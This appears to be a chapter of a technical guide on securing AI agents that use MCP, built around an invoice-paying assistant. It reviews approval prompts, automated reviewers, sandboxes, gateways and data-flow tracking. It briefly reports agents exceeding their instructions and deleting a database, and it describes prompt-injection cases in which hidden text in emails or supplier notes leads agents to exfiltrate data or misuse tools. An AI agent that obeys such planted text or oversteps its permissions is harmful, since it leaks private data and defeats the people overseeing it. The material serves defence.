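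## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

A person who checks a payment or an email before an agent sends it can prevent irreversible damage. Many hosts therefore ask for approval, a person's explicit consent to a particular action before it runs. Approval prevents damage only if the person notices what is wrong, and in tests people often didn't.

### Where approval can take place

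The host can pause before sending a call to show the clerk the tool and its inputs. Because it has the whole conversation, it can also show which emails the assistant has read. But it doesn't have the accounting records, so it can't warn the clerk that the supplier's bank account changed yesterday. The accounting server can pause partway through a call and show what its records contain, but it has no access to the conversation.

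The company can also have a colleague release the assistant's draft payments in the accounting system. The colleague logs in with credentials that the assistant doesn't have, so the check still works if the host has a fault or skips its own approval prompt. Each release takes a second person's time, so this method suits large payments but not every search.

MCP leaves all this to developers. The NSA warns that some implementations have no way to build approvals in.

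### How a server asks during a call

The accounting server can use the `input_required` result, introduced in July 2026, to have the clerk confirm a payment. It schedules nothing at first and returns something like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_payment": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay 1,840 euros to supplier S-2071 on 18 December?",
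        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approve"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "protected data for the server"
}
```

The `inputRequests` field contains the questions, and `requestedSchema` defines the form of the answer, here a yes or no. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is asking and to let the clerk decline or cancel. The client then sends the payment call again with the answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`. The answer includes one of three actions: `accept` if the clerk submitted the form, `decline` if the clerk refused, and `cancel` if the clerk closed the window without choosing. The server should schedule the payment only if the action is `accept` and `approve` is true. It should not set a default value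 for `approve`, because clients are supposed to fill in defaults before the user sees the form.

The server then has to check that the answer belongs to this payment. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that `requestState` include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's main inputs, all protected against tampering. Without the digest, a faulty or malicious client could attach the clerk's consent for 1,840 euros to a call for 18,400. These measures don't stop a client from reusing the same consent, so the server has to enforce single use itself.

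Even a valid answer doesn't prove that a person gave it. MCP allows the client to collect answers from the user "or other sources", and the MCP kit for Ruby gets them from a function that the developer supplies, which could accept everything. For stronger proof, the server can send the clerk to a web page to log in and confirm the payment. MCP requires this route for passwords and payment credentials, which must not pass through the client. In this mode, `accept` means only that the clerk agreed to open the page, so the server has to check its own records for the confirmation. The page offers little extra protection if the agent can operate the clerk's browser.

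Some clients don't support questions, and servers must not send them any. With such a client, the accounting server should refuse a payment that needs confirmation instead of scheduling it without asking.

### Labels that describe what a tool can do

To decide when to ask for approval, a host needs some idea of what each tool does. Server authors can give a tool four labels, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls hints.

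| Label | What it states | Value if the author leaves it out | How a host might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data | True | Warn before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Treat its results as untrusted |

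By default, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as if it could destroy data. But the server's author writes the labels, and the protocol does not check them. A malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a host that relies on the label will run it without a person's approval. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

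Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that assigns its own labels after reading each tool's name, description and inputs. In simulations that each banned one kind of action, such as deleting, the model let through 14% of the tools that performed the banned action and blocked 4% of those that didn't. A tool's author could also deceive the model, because the author writes the text it reads. The invoice assistant has so few tools that someone in the company can label them by hand.

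Even an accurate label describes only the tool, so the email tool has the same label whether the assistant sends a thank-you note or a price list. The host could reduce this problem by asking for approval of outgoing messages once the assistant has read outside content.

### What a high approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some requests, although some rejections may be a matter of taste.

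To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts with automated review. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if repeated prompts tire people.

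Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Programmers can often reverse a bad edit after they notice it, but a clerk can't stop an email that the assistant has already sent.

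*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without an approval prompt. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Does more information help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts lead to better decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send this file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

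Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
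| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. Arranging the facts around their effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the margin of error includes no difference. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people don't expect half of all requests to be unsafe.

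A careful reviewer can still miss a problem by checking the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A clerk could make the same mistake by carefully comparing a payment with a forged invoice without opening the purchase order.

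### Choosing what to review

Suppose the invoice assistant makes 200 tool calls a day. Reviewing each for 10 seconds takes about 33 minutes. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with the shortest screen and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, so a 10-second review would achieve little. At 33 seconds each, the time their best screen required, the 200 calls would take almost two hours. If only ten calls move money or send something outside the company, the clerk can review just those, spend two minutes on each, and finish in 20 minutes.

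Reviewing an action is worthwhile if *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *w*, where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, and *w* the cost of the review. Suppose the clerk's time costs 40 euros an hour, so a two-minute review costs 1.33 euros. If one payment in a hundred is wrong and the clerk catches half of the wrong ones, a review is worthwhile when the loss would exceed about 267 euros.

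Four properties of an action change the result:

- **Reversibility.** If the company can cancel a payment until its due date and usually notices mistakes by then, the expected loss is much smaller than the amount. A draft that nobody has sent can cause almost no loss.
- **Amount.** A larger payment means a larger loss. An email has no amount, so the company has to estimate what the attached data would be worth to a competitor or a fraudster.
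- **Recipient.** A new supplier or a changed bank account makes an error or fraud more likely, and the money is harder to recover.
- **Source of the instruction.** A payment that the clerk requested by name is less likely to be wrong than one that an email suggested. If the chance of error rises to 5%, a review pays off above about 53 euros.

The source is the hardest property to judge. The host can record that the assistant read an outside email before it wrote the payment call, but this happens with almost every invoice, so it is more useful to check where each input came from. For example, an amount that matches the purchase order needs less attention than one that appears only in the email.

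For the accounts department, these considerations lead to a short list.

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Search, look up a record or write a draft | None |
| Pay a known supplier up to 250 euros, matching the purchase order | None, within a daily limit |
| Pay a larger amount, or one that doesn't match the order | The clerk |
| Pay a new supplier or a changed bank account | The clerk, after telephoning the supplier on a known number |
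| Send company data to an outsider | The clerk, with the full message and attachments on the screen |
| Pay more than 5,000 euros | Two people in the accounting system, without the assistant |

Adding items to the list "to be safe" can make it less effective. If people catch less as prompts accumulate, each needless review lowers *c* for the important ones.

The company should set these rules itself, because individuals tend to put off the decision. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed each action separately, and another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The group that set rules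 chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules (81%), so it still had to make most decisions during the task. It blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group without rules.

The rules may not explain the whole gap, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 people in the group with rules who were asked to approve a telephone call to the airport did so, perhaps because they found the call useful. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the agent had permission.

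### What the approver has to see

An approval is only as good as the information on the screen. For the paper supplier's invoice, the clerk would need something like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay 1,840 euros to supplier S-2071 on 18 December |
| Effect | The money goes to the account on file since 2023; cancellation is possible until 17 December |
| Origin | Clerk 114 asked to pay this week's invoice; the amount comes from an email of 3 December |
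| Independent check | The purchase order is for 1,840 euros, and nobody has paid it yet |

The host should take these facts from the call and from company records, never from the model's summary, because a manipulated model may describe a harmful call as safe. It should show every input in full, because an attacker can otherwise push stolen data out of view, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. If any input changes after the clerk agrees, the host has to ask again. Hossain and colleagues also recommend quoting the user's original limits word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember them.

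Tracing the origin of data is difficult. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to do this detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would not have appeared on the screen. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how 303 people responded to agents that deceived them, and concluded that good warnings interrupt the work and are easy to verify. A link to the purchase order beside the amount makes a warning easy to verify.

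The NSA points out that once a user approves a connection to a server, the server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone's approval. Suppose the clerk chose "always allow" for a payment tool that accepts only supplier IDs, and an update then lets the tool accept any account number, which the clerk never agreed to. The host should therefore cancel its standing approvals for a tool whenever the tool's definition changes.

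### Can another model do the reviewing?

In automated review, a model allows or blocks each action instead of a person. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code and made it the default for several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

In the design that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, agents can read data and edit files inside the project without review. For everything else, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This stops instructions hidden in a file from reaching the reviewer directly, and stops the agent from arguing for a bad action. It also means the reviewer can't check facts that appear only in the results, such as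 whether the assistant found S-2071 in the supplier records or made it up. A blocked agent can try a safer approach, but a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The measured error rates vary enormously.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
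| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: the commands planted in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, tested an early version in April on tasks that didn't specify how far the agent was allowed to go. File edits that the reviewer never received made up 36.8% of the actions, and it missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the rest. The 17% and the 81% are consistent, because a reviewer has more trouble when the request itself is unclear. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, an error that a vague request such as "Pay the paper people" can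 also lead to.

The strongest argument for automated review is that its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

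In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the tests show little about how well the reviewer works. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command also can't detect harm inside the program that the command starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files, and paired each task with a harmless version that used the same command. Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access. A model then reviews what the command did, and the system either keeps the changes or discards them.

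Replacing Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the matched harmless cases. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the reduction was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these rates don't measure Anthropic's product. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to the reviewer.

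Nobody can try out a bank transfer and then discard it, but a preview from the accounting server can give a human or model reviewer similar evidence.

Using both kinds of reviewer helps only if the person is paying attention. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A clerk with ten requests a day and the purchase order on the screen might add much more, but Anthropic did not test that. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The invoice company could have a model check every call and ask the clerk to approve only the payments and emails on its list.

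## Which limits hold even if the model is fooled?

A clerk or a reviewing model can miss a harmful action. Other defences that rely on judging text can also fail, including training a model to resist injections, filtering its inputs and scanning tool descriptions. These defences make each attack less likely to succeed, but a limit that other software enforces does not depend on the model's output. If the invoice assistant has no access to the payroll system, an attacker who completely controls the model still can't use it to read salaries.

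As a rule of thumb, Microsoft suggests that designers assume anything an agent can do for its user can also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection. The table shows what each defence can guarantee under that assumption.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training, filters, detectors, reviewing models | Nothing for a single attack, only a lower success rate on attacks like those in the tests | Attackers not finding new wording |
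| A short list of tools | A missing tool can't run | No remaining tool can do the same harm |
| A gateway with a policy | A forbidden call does not reach the server | Every call passes the gateway, and the policy is right |
| Isolated execution | Code reaches only the files and systems it was given | The sandbox has no flaw and no way around it |
| A list of outgoing destinations | Data goes only to listed addresses | Nobody can collect stolen data at a listed address |
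| Data-flow tracking | Private data goes only to its permitted readers | The labels are right, and the software sees every transfer |

A reference monitor is a component that checks every access and that the controlled program can't bypass. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that an agent's monitor must sit outside the model. A monitor placed there can still have incomplete rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its own enforcement by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model had already been fooled. Across four simulated settings, 18 attacks still succeeded.

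### Fewer tools, and a check on each call

When the clerk asks only for a summary of this week's invoices, the host can offer the tools for searching and reading but not those for paying and sending. It has to choose before the model reads any outside text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. The model picked the necessary tools at the start of each task, and successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the task also needed.

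An assistant that pays invoices needs the payment tool, so the company also needs a gateway that checks how the assistant uses it. Since July 2026, a remote call has carried its method and tool name in the HTTP headers. In the format of the sample request from Model Context Protocol, the main parts of a payment call look roughly like this:

```http
Mcp-Name: schedule_payment
Mcp-Method: tools/call

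{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "schedule_payment",
            "arguments": {"supplier_id": "S-2071",
                          "amount": 1840,
                          "pay_on": "2026-12-18"}}}
```

The lines above the gap are headers, and the rest is the body. A gateway that reads only the headers can refuse payment calls from the marketing department's assistant, or stop the accounts assistant after 50 payments in a day. But the headers are identical for a payment of 1,840 euros and one of 18,400, so the gateway has to read the body as well to enforce a limit on the amount. It should also refuse a call whose header and body name different tools, because a faulty or malicious client could otherwise put a harmless name in the header. Local servers don't use HTTP, so the host has to route their messages through a separate check.

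The NSA warns that gateways that can inspect MCP messages are still limited and maturing. Even a perfect gateway might lack the facts it needs. The payment call contains the amount but doesn't show whether the model took it from a purchase order or a stranger's email. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) argues more generally that enforcement depends on the information available at the checkpoint.

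Rules on individual calls can still prevent many attacks. Progent, a research system, checks each call against a policy of permitted tools and inputs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

The result depends on who writes the policy. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) had 15 open-weight models, most of them small, write their own Progent policies from the user's request. The policies were too loose to stop every attack on 14 of the 15 models, yet strict enough to reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 43.8%. Someone who knows how the company pays its suppliers should write the invoice assistant's policy, or at least check it.

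### Isolated execution and outgoing traffic

An agent that can run commands may reach files and websites without calling an MCP server, so a gateway would miss that access. The NSA recommends isolating each tool with operating system mechanisms, such as AppArmor or SELinux on Linux, and explicitly denying access to any files or networks the server does not need. It also recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed addresses and methods. If the accounting server can contact only the bank, an instruction to upload records to an attacker's website fails when the server tries to connect.

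An agent can still leak data through an address on the permitted list. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent published private data on GitHub itself, which any programmer's list would permit. Email has the same problem, because every message leaves through the same mail server, whoever the recipient is. The company therefore needs a separate list of permitted recipients in the email tool.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures with the way a computer protects itself from its users. The operating system's kernel checks each request to open a file or use the network, whether or not the user is honest. In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted user, the software that runs the loop is the kernel, and the tools are the requests the kernel accepts. An operating system also gives each program its own memory.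 Agents lack this separation, so the results of all their tools end up in one context.

The researchers then attacked four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw is the best known, IronClaw is a security-focused alternative, Nanobot is a minimal one, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The attacker either sent the agent messages or supplied a malicious add-on. For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded at least once in three tries.

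| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The way tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between tools | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's program, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

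Sandboxing made the clearest difference. In the third row, OpenClaw failed every test, while the other three agents blocked all or most of the attacks. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default. Neither does Nanobot, but the researchers switched its sandbox on. None of the agents stopped one user from reading another's data or blocked messages to people the agent had no reason to contact.

IronClaw's sandbox covers tools that the agent calls directly, but not those it calls through an MCP server. A company that connects the agent to MCP servers has to isolate those servers separately.

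### How data-flow tracking works

A sandbox can control which systems the email tool contacts, but not whether a message contains another supplier's prices. Data-flow tracking, also called information-flow control, can control that by giving each value one label for its source, trusted or untrusted, and another for the people who may read it.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Trusted | Anyone |
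| The paper supplier's email address and payment date, from the accounting system | Trusted | Staff and the paper supplier |
| Other suppliers' prices, from the accounting system | Trusted | Staff |
| An email from outside | Untrusted | Staff and the sender |

A result inherits the labels of all its inputs. It is trusted only if every input is trusted, and only people who may read every input may read it. If two inputs have the reader sets *R*₁ and *R*₂, the result's readers are *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂. Only staff may therefore read a summary of the paper supplier's payment date and the other suppliers' prices.

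Ordinary code outside the model applies the rules. A simplified version for sending email looks like this:

```python
def combine(a, b):
    return Label(
        trusted=a.trusted and b.trusted,
        readers=a.readers & b.readers,
    )

def may_send(decision, recipient, body):
    return (
        decision.label.trusted
        and recipient.label.trusted
        and recipient.value in body.label.readers
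    )
```

Here `decision` carries the combined labels of everything the model had read when it chose to send the email.

The clerk asks the assistant to tell the paper supplier when its payment will arrive. The model looks up the supplier's email address and the payment date, then writes an email to that address. The software allows the call and sends the email because everything the model has read is trusted and the supplier may read all of it.

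The clerk asks the assistant to deal with a new invoice, and the email contains a hidden instruction. The model reads it, fetches the other suppliers' prices and writes an email containing them to an address given in the message. The call to send this email is refused for three reasons, each sufficient on its own. The decision to send it is untrusted because it followed an outside email, the address is untrusted because it came from that email, and only staff may read the prices. Translating or summarising the prices would not help the attacker, because the new text inherits their label.

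Costa and colleagues point out that the rule about readers is not enough by itself. An injected instruction to pay an invoice twice reveals nothing private, so the software also has to check that the decision behind any consequential action is trusted.

The software that runs this check can't detect which words influenced the model, so it has to treat everything the model writes after reading an outside email as untrusted. The assistant therefore can't pay anything once it has opened a single invoice.

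### Keeping outside text away from the planning

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, deals with this by separating planning from reading. A planning model receives only the clerk's request and writes a program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside text. As the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it, an interpreter runs the program, tracks how values depend on each other and checks the policy at each tool call. For the clerk's request, the program might be:

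```python
email = inbox.find("invoice from the paper supplier")
total = read_value(email, "total due", type="number")
due = read_value(email, "due date", type="date")
supplier = accounting.find_supplier("paper supplier")
accounting.schedule_payment(supplier.id, total, due)
```

The planning model writes the program before anyone opens the email, so a hidden paragraph in the email can't add a line to it. But the paragraph could still lead the second model to return the wrong total. The planning model also has to write code for results it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that someone must first describe the output format of every tool. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

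FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop of model and tool calls. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If the only possible answers are yes and no, an attacker can influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. The company running the assistant may then let it act on the answer. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

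ChainCaps uses a different label. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach to each value a list of the places it may still go, such as the clerk's screen or a certain web address. When a tool produces a result *y* from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the permitted destinations are

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where *B* is a value's list and Pass(*t*) is the most that tool *t* may ever pass on. A value can lose destinations on its way through several tools but never gain one. ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither side needs any changes. Someone does have to write a manifest for each tool, a file that describes what data the tool supplies and where it can send data.

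Xu and colleagues designed CapLite for small models, which often can't write the programs CaMeL requires. The model lists every call that will change something before it reads any results. Code then rejects any recipient, amount or account that isn't in the user's request, unless the user confirms it. If the clerk asks the assistant to "pay this week's invoice", the amount is only in the email, so the clerk would have to confirm it.

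### Attacks stopped, tasks lost and extra cost

| Design and test | Successful attacks, before → after | Ordinary tasks completed, before → after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL: 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo | 16.7% → 0.14% | 59.4% → 24.9% | 94,000 tokens per run instead of 28,000 |
| CapLite: the same test | 16.7% → 0% | 59.4% → 28.1% | 17,000 tokens per run instead of 28,000 |
| FIDES: GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 152 → 0 attacks | 84% → 50%, averaged over four settings | Another model call for each question about hidden text |
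| ChainCaps: five larger models on 82 tasks | 25–68% → 0–4.8% | 100% → 96–100% | 0.13 milliseconds per tool call |

All four designs stopped nearly every attack, but the rows can't be used to rank them because the models and tasks differ. CaMeL's row comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested 15 models, 13 of them with at most 12 billion parameters. One of these models failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL with a stronger model solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

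CaMeL adds more overhead when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover many possible situations in advance. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the defended agent used 1.6 times as much input and produced 35 times as much output as an undefended one. The defended agent had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

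The policy checks in FIDES provided the security, and the variables helped the agent complete more tasks. The same checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent, but that agent completed only 42% of the tasks. The advantage of FIDES over this agent grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of harder legitimate tasks, or 20% if it cleared its record of the context between tasks. It seemed to interfere very little with ordinary tasks, but Jiang and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and most of the ordinary ones fitted the policy.

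AgentDojo is also becoming too easy. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left it out of their tests because current leading models resist its attacks without any defence. When a design with such a model lets no attacks through, the result is therefore little evidence that the design works. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks, which succeeded in 17.5% of cases against an undefended agent and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to detect injections, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, in which case CaMeL stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor.

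### What data-flow tracking leaves open

Labels show where a value came from, not whether it is true. If a supplier's invoice states 2,840 euros instead of 1,840, CaMeL's second model can extract the number correctly and the program can pay it, unless the policy requires a match with the purchase order. A fixed format does not solve this because, as Kravchenko and colleagues note, a manipulated model can still choose a false answer from a list of permitted ones. A trusted source can also be wrong, for example if a fraudster has persuaded an employee to change a supplier's address.

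Badly written policy manifests can undo most of the protection. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed all the ordinary tasks when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written using a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and half the ordinary tasks failed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that writing manifests is the main obstacle to using ChainCaps, rather than speed or the choice of model.

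These designs also assume the servers are honest. FIDES and CapLite treat tool descriptions as trusted, so a company still has to review and fingerprint them. With ChainCaps, a malicious server could hide what a tool does or declare overly broad permissions. The proxy also can't follow data that a command passes to another command on the same computer, or that a script sends later. For this reason, *Flowsh* (2026) extends tracking to the command shell.

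An attacker can also learn something from an action that contains no private data. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the company's balance is above 10,000 euros, the email reveals that the balance is above that amount. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything private. CapLite also does not stop an injection that only changes the assistant's answer to the clerk, for example by adding a false warning with a fraudster's telephone number.

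Finally, tracking does little to prevent the agent's own mistakes. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database was not following an outsider's instructions, so a check on trusted sources might well have allowed the deletion.

### Where existing products place their defences

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 commercial and research defences for MCP. It sorted 49 attacks by the system layer that should stop them, then judged which attacks each defence could address. None of the 13 defences is a data-flow design like those above.

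| Layer | Highest coverage by any one defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard |
| Host application | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client | 36% | MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender and AIM-MCP |
| Server and its tools | 50% | MCP-Guardian and ToolHive |
| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registries and software supply | 100% | ToolHive |

These percentages are judgements based on what each product is designed to do. Nobody ran the attacks, so an attack counted as covered might still succeed. Some categories are tiny. The network layer has four attacks, so 50% means two. The survey's text credits only MCP-Gateway with any network coverage, but its table gives two other products 25% each. It also lists software supply among the neglected layers, although ToolHive supposedly covers every attack there.

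The finding about the host is more convincing. The host is the last place where a company's own software can stop a call before it leaves, and no product covers even half of the attacks that Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign to it. They suggest that vendors tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect. A company that buys a scanner for tool descriptions may therefore still have nothing that checks the calls its agent makes.

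### Do strict limits make an agent useless?

People want an agent because it can act on what it reads, and strict limits interfere with that. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. Costa and colleagues counted 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its chat tasks as ones where the right next step depended on data the agent had not yet read. An invoice assistant that refuses to act on invoices is safe but not useful, so a company might reasonably prefer a detector that misses a few attacks.

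A refusal need not end the task. When APPA refuses a call, it returns a list of ways to make the call acceptable. The clerk can approve that exact call, or a trusted program can remove the private details. The agent can also open a separate session that reads the outside text and returns only fixed fields, such as a number or a choice from a list. On simulated office work, APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, compared with 90% to 92.5% without enforcement, and no attack succeeded in 600 attempts. Removing the list of remedies cut one model's completion rate from 88% to 35% and did not improve security.

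This evidence is promising but narrow. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the 20 office scenarios themselves and ran them repeatedly. They also tested two FIDES set-ups, which completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. But they chose the FIDES policies too, and left out some of the rules the scenarios tested, such as exactly who may receive a file, so the results reflect those policies more than FIDES itself.

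Other work tries to avoid refusals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on FIDES by giving the model the rules in advance, so that it can plan around them and ask the user to vouch for outside data when it has to. The user may approve too readily, but should face far fewer decisions than with a prompt for every call. Better design probably can't restore all the lost usefulness. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that rearranging the agents and their tools restores only part of it. The rest depends on deciding when restricted data may be released.

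The invoice company can avoid much of the conflict by having the assistant take only an invoice number from each email when the clerk asks it to pay this week's invoices. The accounting server can find the matching purchase order, take the supplier and amount from it, and refuse payment if there is no match or the company has already paid. A false total in the email then has no effect on the payment. Invoices without a purchase order go to the clerk, and the assistant can read, search and write drafts as freely as before.

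## Who is responsible for making these connections safe?

MCP does not require companies to set up limits like these. Model Context Protocol lists security principles for everyone who implements the standard. The first is that users must understand and explicitly consent to every operation and every access to their data. But the maintainers add that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA quotes this sentence in its May 2026 information sheet.

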